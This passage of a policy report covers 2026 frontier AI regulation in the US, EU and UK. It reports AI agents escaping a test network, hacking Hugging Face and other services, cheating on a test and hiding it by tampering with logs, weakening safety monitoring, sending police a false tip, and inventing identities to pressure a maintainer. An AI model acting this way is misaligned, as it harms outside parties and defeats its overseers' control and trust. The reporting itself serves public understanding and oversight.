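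The usual objection to state AI laws is that the largest states end up governing everyone. A company is unlikely to build one frontier model for California and another for Ohio, so Ohioans live with the choices of a legislature they did not elect. This is a fair complaint about democracy but a weak legal argument, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Overriding state laws in 2026 would also not have put Ohioans under a rule their own representatives had written, because no federal rule existed.

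On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let state laws remain in force if they were more protective than the federal one. This removes Carson's main objection, but also much of what the industry wanted, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July version.

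A floor also needs a test of which law is more protective. Suppose federal law gives companies 15 days to report any loss of control over a model, while a state requires a report within 24 hours, but only if someone is hurt. A court could compare the two laws as a whole, or let the state keep its shorter deadline for injuries while the broader federal rule covered everything else. The choice would depend on the bill's exact wording, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

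## 2026: AI agents break into outside systems and the demand for rules returns

While Congress argued over state laws, the Trump administration grew more interested in voluntary testing of frontier models. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in existing software, an ability that attackers could use to break into sensitive systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but experts soon realised that other companies had similar models or would have them before long.

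In May, CAISI extended its voluntary testing agreements to five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a change of direction, but noted reports that the administration had pushed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, out of the centre after four days in the job. Chris Fall became its director instead.

### The June order

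Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two weeks after postponing it over worries that it would stifle innovation. An earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to new models before release. After the industry complained of overregulation, the final order asked for 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

According to the Congressional Research Service, security agencies were to write a classified test of hacking ability, and a model that did well enough on it would count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then let the government examine the model for 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies had until 1 August to design the test and the terms of access.

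A developer could also refuse and release the model without breaking any rule. The order's section on frontier models creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to a disclaimer in the order quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Because the test measured hacking ability, a model dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of pathogens, might not count as covered.

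The administration had meanwhile taken the much more forceful step of requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service mentioned the suspension in July but did not name the law that officials relied on. So the administration was willing to stop a model it saw as a threat to national security, but a single case gives other developers little idea of which other models it would stop.

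The administration did not make its expectations much clearer that summer. On 4 August it called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House to clear up confusion about how it would treat frontier models. But it kept the resulting rulebook private, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about that (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). By then, OpenAI's agents had caused a more urgent problem for Washington.

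### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, without some of the safeguards of a released product. They escaped a test network that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and data for other developers, to steal the answers to the test. A letter from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions. The agents also took over a machine on a third company's network and found logins that let them into four other online services.

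Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the test. Roughly 1,200 of them shared a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter said the agents had worked out ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs.

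The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI did not know its agents had escaped, and that it traced the attack to its own products only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. After OpenAI published its own report in late August, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said it was "reckless" of the company not to have acted more drastically once its researchers realised the agents had gone rogue. Both accounts could be true if staff had noticed misbehaviour inside the test without knowing that it had spread outside.

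OpenAI slowed the release of its model and let a team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, described the investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had picked the investigators and given them six days of supervised access, and that the investigators could not rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis. The investigation was still more outside scrutiny than any law required, but OpenAI decided how much to allow.

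The Hugging Face breach was the largest of several incidents that came to light between July and October.

| When it happened | What the model did | How those affected found out |
|---|---|---|
| May and August | An Anthropic model in testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website | Anthropic told the department on 8 October |
| June | An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | The Australian government learned of it in September |
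| July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack itself |
| July | An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | The police learned the source after about two months |

The direct harm in the two Anthropic cases was small. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The police had marked the tip as spam. The delays were more serious, because an outsider who does not know an AI agent was involved cannot look for other damage. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and published a report on 9 October. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

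Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government was planning tougher measures against AI companies. The government was in an awkward position because the agent belonged to a foreign company that had taken months to tell it about the breach.

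Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Four days later OpenAI described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These numbers depend on how hard the companies looked and how much they chose to publish, as well as how often their agents misbehaved. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, worried that many incidents might never become public.

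### States, senators and courts

State officials reacted first. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI while a Republican administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

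That last request would have been a regulatory limit on testing if the attorneys general had been able to impose it. But their letter was not binding, and a judge might have hesitated to order a halt, because companies and governments need to know how well a model can hack before its release. The letter was more persuasive in saying that OpenAI should prove its test network was secure before running such a test again.

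On 24 August Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents that a court can enforce. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. A deception case usually needs a misleading statement or practice, and Alabama might find one in what OpenAI had told customers about its safety. The escape itself fits such a law less well, because its main victim was another AI company.

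In Congress, Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and asked for internal documents. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He had to ask because the federal duty to report on frontier models had ended along with Biden's order in January 2025.

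The senators were also responding to warnings from inside the industry. That week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he thought there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Hawley used these statements to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

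Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. Much of the discussion was about who pays when an agent causes damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, answered that victims could already try negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection claims. Criminal laws are harder to apply, because they traditionally require proof that a person intended the act, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Ohm wanted Congress to consider strict liability for agents that injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure, which would make a company pay even if it had been careful.

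Senators disagreed about whether competition with China made stricter rules too risky for the United States. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. His argument is a good reason not to assume that China will have no safeguards, but it does not show whether China would slow its development to get them.

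A day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. It asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and did not seek money. Such an order would mostly repeat existing law, but OpenAI could face contempt penalties for breaking it. Since the group was not the victim of the attack, it may first have to show that it has the right to sue. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

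Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House also preferred lawsuits to new rules, and that experts doubted whether American law covers rogue agents. Liability can make companies more careful before a release, but a victim must be able to identify the agent's owner and prove the damage. In most of the incidents above, the people affected did not know for months that an AI company was involved.

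### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to join the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*).

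The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration announced dates it had agreed with the signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which show what the four layers involve.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Announce a plan and timetable | Have minimum internal standards in place |
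| Internal safety team | Form the team | No further step |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | No further step |
| Independent board committee | No step | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

Nobody could tell whether companies had kept their 2023 commitments, and these dates fix that weakness. In January, anyone will be able to ask Meta for the name of its auditor. But the standards are internal, each company hires its own auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The board committees only have to "aim" to meet.

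The dated steps also don't require a company to delay a model. Suppose that two weeks before launch, an auditor learns that a network-maintenance agent has escaped from its test network three times. The company could note the finding, launch on schedule and still meet every deadline in the table. On this point the accord's timetable is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which at least included a promise to hold back models that were too risky.

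Trump called the accord "morally binding". No authority can fine a company for ignoring it, though the FTC might pursue one that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to police themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The signed text was more cautious and said it might make sense over time to turn its steps into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

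There is a reasonable case for starting with rules that companies accept for themselves. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, suggested that such rules could lead to some form of certification, and that statehouses might follow. California's SB 53 had already turned existing industry practice into law. But the White House had described the 2023 commitments as a bridge to government action, and three years later Congress had not legislated.

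### The demand for incident reports

Ten days after the signing, Anthropic's disclosures led the administration to harden its tone. On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, declared that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

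The statement cited no statute and named no penalty, so it had a weaker legal basis than Biden's reporting requirement, which rested on the Defense Production Act. Trump had revoked that requirement twenty-one months earlier, and his officials were now demanding information from the same companies.

Officials had other ways to apply pressure. Companies want government contracts and good relations with the president, and the administration had already made Anthropic suspend access to one model. A company might therefore obey a demand that no court would enforce. But whether it obeyed would depend on what it feared or wanted from the officials in charge at the time, and a small developer with no federal business would have less reason to comply.

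On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was to build a system through which AI companies could warn the government early about breaches. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

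In November the task force addressed the victims of AI-powered attacks. It urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported their weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). A hospital may well be slow to report a break-in if the report could bring a fine, so the advice could produce useful information. The advice placed no duty on the developers whose agents might carry out the attacks.

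The FTC had stronger legal authority. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helped lead the task force. Under existing consumer law the agency could compel answers and seek orders against unfair or deceptive practices, but it had no general power to decide whether a frontier model was safe enough to release.

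### Bills that failed or waited

On the day of the accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The board would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. Companies would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

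In the example of the escaping agent, the board would already have had the agent for a month when the company was two weeks from launch, and might have found the fault itself. Its power to stop the launch would have depended on what its standards required. The 30-day deadline for an ordinary incident report would have been less useful, because the company could have met it after the release.

Early access would also have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was still testing one of the models. Preventing such accidents requires rules on how companies run their own tests. Warner's security controls might have provided such rules if the board had applied the controls to companies' internal work. The June order's 30-day window has the same limitation as early access, and so does any other rule tied to a product's release.

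Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal law must also deal with differing state laws. He warned against legislating hastily.

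Cruz had a point about haste, because the bill did not yet have a number and the Senate was being asked to pass it on the spot. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported it. Warner said he had not spoken to a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Cruz said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Hawley argued in The Washington Post that day for mandatory national-security tests before deployment. Members of both parties supported some kind of law, but they did not agree on which one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised only "steady hands" and further deliberation.

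Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, gave the main argument against relying on the accord. He said AI companies were preparing some of the largest share sales in history and would have to choose between restraint and a higher valuation. Disclosure can ease that conflict if investors fear a scandal, but it does less if they are more afraid of the company falling behind a competitor.

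Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, introduced a much stronger bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It resembles the pause letter of 2023, except that the government would enforce the pause on all American developers, though not on foreign ones.

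The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. A ban needs a list of such traits, because waiting until a system is plainly superintelligent would defeat its purpose, but a broad list would ban current products too. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already existed. Casar later called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

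### What was binding by early December

By early December, the breaches had not led to any new federal statute or regulation for frontier developers. Executive Order 14409 instructed agencies, the accord relied on promises, and the October demand for incident reports had no stated legal basis. The FRONTIER Act and the proposals from Warner and from Sanders and Casar were still bills, and they will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress under Democratic control takes over.

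The companies did have to answer subpoenas from Alabama and the FTC, and they faced general laws on hacking, negligence and deception that no court had yet applied to an agent acting against its owner's wishes. California's SB 53 was also in force, but its duty to report a loss of control probably did not cover the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody. If another company's agents had broken into a similar business on 5 December and hurt nobody, the White House would have expected an immediate report, but no federal AI law would have required one.

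## The European Union's AI Act, from adoption to postponement

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. These rules were already law when AI agents began breaking into outside systems in 2026. That summer the EU postponed much of the Act, but mostly the parts that cover other kinds of AI.

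### The fight over general-purpose models

The Act nearly lost its rules for frontier models in the last weeks of negotiation. In June 2023 the European Parliament had added duties for developers of the models behind products such as ChatGPT, and by the autumn negotiators for Parliament and the member states were close to agreeing on stricter rules for the most powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy objected. Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting on 10 November, and about a week later the three governments circulated a paper proposing that model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first with no penalties.

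The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself. IBM had told the US Senate much the same in May. The argument suits harms such as unfair hiring better than catastrophic misuse. There was also a commercial motive. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. Smaller European software firms had the opposite interest, because if the law put no duties on model developers, firms building products on their models would have to answer for faults that only the developers could fix.

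Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The three governments got their codes, a high threshold for the strictest duties, and lighter treatment for most models whose weights anyone can download. Parliament got binding duties enforced by fines. The threshold probably made the deal easier to accept, because few models exceeded it at the time and none was European. Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states gave final approval on 21 May, the same day companies made their pledges at Seoul.

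### Duties for models with systemic risk

Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models.

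A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. The power to designate smaller models partly answers Gavin Newsom's objection to California's SB 1047, that a law for the largest models would miss dangerous small ones. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves, whereas the FRONTIER Act in Congress would let American officials only raise theirs.

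A developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents, and what it is doing about them, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks these duties cover. The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

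The Act doesn't say how much testing is enough. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Companies can comply in other ways, but signing the code makes it easier to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with catastrophic risk.

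That chapter resembles the Seoul pledges. Signatories set their own limits for acceptable risk and promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge it to be within them. An authority can now question that judgement, but the company still decides first, and the Act has no test that a model must pass before release. A company whose network-maintenance agent escaped from a test network two weeks before launch could decide that the risk was acceptable, launch on schedule and send the Commission its reasoning at about the same time.

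### Powers from 2 August 2026

For the first year nobody could enforce these duties. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. American officials had similar access to frontier models only because the companies agreed to it.

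The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, examine a model itself or through independent experts, and then require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. These steps take time, so the power is better suited to withdrawing a model already on sale than to stopping a launch at short notice.

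The office is also small. A Commission official quoted by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counted 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to those two teams, the teams would have 110 staff, fewer than the minimum of 160 supervisory staff that the organisation Pour Demain recommended for 2030.

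### The liability proposal and the case for delay

Political support for AI regulation had weakened in Brussels by the time the model duties started to apply. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people and businesses sue over harm from AI. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and in some cases would have presumed that the company's carelessness caused the harmful output unless the company proved otherwise.

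The directive had never become law, but its withdrawal left a gap. A revised product-liability law, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of fault. However, only individuals can claim under it, for losses such as injury or damaged property. A European company that suffered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary national law and work out for itself what had gone wrong inside the developer's systems.

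In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They said unclear and overlapping rules were holding Europe back. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, ruled out any pause. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had partly blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in technology in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. In September 2025 he asked for a pause on the high-risk rules alone, and on 19 November the Commission proposed something close to that.

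The practical case for delay was better than the general complaint about competitiveness. The high-risk rules require companies to manage risks, use suitable data and keep a human in charge, but leave the details to technical standards. Those standards were late, as were many of the national bodies that were supposed to supervise the rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the changes, attributes the heavier-than-expected burden of compliance to these delays. Making a hospital supplier comply in August with a standard due the following year is hard to defend. But this argument did not apply to the frontier duties, for which the code of practice was ready.

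### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI would have applied. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers had expected a deal in April but disagreed over AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Position after the Omnibus | Type of change |
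|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16-month delay |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12-month delay |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Mostly left to machinery law | Transfer |
| Duty to train staff in AI | 2 February 2025 | Still in force, in weaker form | Softening |
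| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Four-month delay |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

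Most of this only postpones the duties, which take effect on fixed dates without another vote. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being ready, with those dates only as a last resort. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they don't ensure that the standards will be ready, and legislators can postpone the dates again.

The amending law weakened a duty that already applied, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended Act, states that it rolled back nothing already in force. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support such knowledge. The amending law also did more than delay the rules for AI in machines. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes a move to a sectoral approach, in which such AI comes mainly under machinery law. Machinery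 law is supposed to adopt equivalent requirements in time, so the change amounts to a repeal only if that never happens.

The ban adds a new restriction to the Act. It covers systems intended to make such images and general image tools whose developers have not taken reasonable precautions against that use. Six months before the Omnibus took effect, the Commission opened an investigation of X, Musk's social network, over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The legislators who were easing the Act for business were therefore also willing to tighten it when the harm was visible and the victims were easy to identify.

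The delay matters for catastrophic risk mainly in peripheral cases. The high-risk category includes AI that helps keep power grids and water supplies running safely, so an agent sold for that job has another 16 months before the high-risk rules apply to it. The model it runs on is still subject to the frontier duties.

### The first enforcement

The Hugging Face breach came to light days before the Commission's new powers began. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, complaining that "Europe's response to it has been silence". But fairly soon, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, with extra questions for those whose models carried systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

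In September Regnier, who had ruled out a pause the year before, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported from Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' escapes, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The office asked about the Hugging Face breach and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, contributed questions. According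 to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also quotes the Commission's more cautious statement that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined a frontier developer or restricted a model under the Act.

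Any case will have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers wrote it so that scientists could try things out without first satisfying a regulator, and they probably did not anticipate an experiment that breaks into another company. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers both companies' incidents, because they happened during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may argue that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model best. It would be a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe.

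If the lawyers are right, the EU's frontier rules have the same gap as the American proposals that tie safety checks to a product's release. The Commission could still ask how a company controls the risks of models it already sells, but it could not punish the escape itself under the Act.

In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and other organisations point out a further weakness, that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and they want the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market.

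### A slowdown rather than a reversal

The EU changed its rules more slowly than Washington, and changed less. President Trump ended the American reporting duty on his first day back in office. The Commission needed almost eight months and the agreement of Parliament and the member states to postpone the high-risk rules, and the frontier duties and the powers to enforce them still took effect on their original dates. The nearest European equivalent to Trump's revocation was the withdrawal of the liability proposal, which the Commission could do alone, but that proposal had never been binding on any company.

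This does not prove that political will on frontier risk was stronger in Brussels. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, who lobbied for relief, while the frontier duties apply to a few developers, most of them American. Keeping the frontier duties caused European politicians little trouble at home, but it may cause them trouble abroad. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law in 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Sending OpenAI a list of questions is much less likely to provoke such a reaction than ordering it to withdraw a model.

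## The United Kingdom's promised frontier AI bill

The Labour Party won the British general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The proposal was much narrower than the EU's AI Act because it concerned only frontier developers. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to enact it.

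### How the bill slipped

The government repeated the commitment in softer words in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws for the coming session of Parliament. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but its list of planned bills did not include one on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a law would come in 2025. The law would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and put AISI, the testing institute founded in 2023, at arm's length from ministers.

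The Guardian reported the first delay in February 2025. Ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas, but it would not appear before the summer. They wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also deal with AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and it would have to wait for the next King's Speech.

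The reason given in June is less convincing than the one given in February. The original bill was short and, according to the Guardian, would have required companies to hand over their models for AISI to test. It would have affected only a few companies. Those same companies were in dispute with musicians, publishers and much of the House of Lords over copyright, so combining the two subjects in one bill delayed the testing rules until the harder question of copyright could be dealt with.

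A new session of Parliament opened in 2026, but no bill followed. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reported in October that the government had not legislated on the most powerful models. The government had gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. Officials had also worked on compulsory pre-release testing, but that work lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister.

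Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the science and technology department, which had been responsible for the bill. He moved science into an enlarged business department and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, notes that Burnham said he had needed persuading to give Narayan the seat.

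### From safety to security

Kyle had renamed AISI the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement. He said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the decision not to focus on bias, because its founding plan had included tests for discrimination.

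The AI Security Institute continued to research loss of control after it was renamed. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It was also attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, to see how easily a model could get past them.

In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an agent it was testing that summer had tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and had invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, as was standard in its hacking tests, so the agent had not escaped. Any British rule on how to contain models during testing would therefore need to cover the government's testers too.

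AISI has more than a hundred technical experts and a good reputation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that AISI published its findings within six days. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

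A company can still choose not to submit a model to AISI. The institute has no legal power to demand one, because ministers created it without a statute and the bill that would have provided the power never reached Parliament.

### September 2026: AISI loses access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model beforehand, although similar American organisations had received it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

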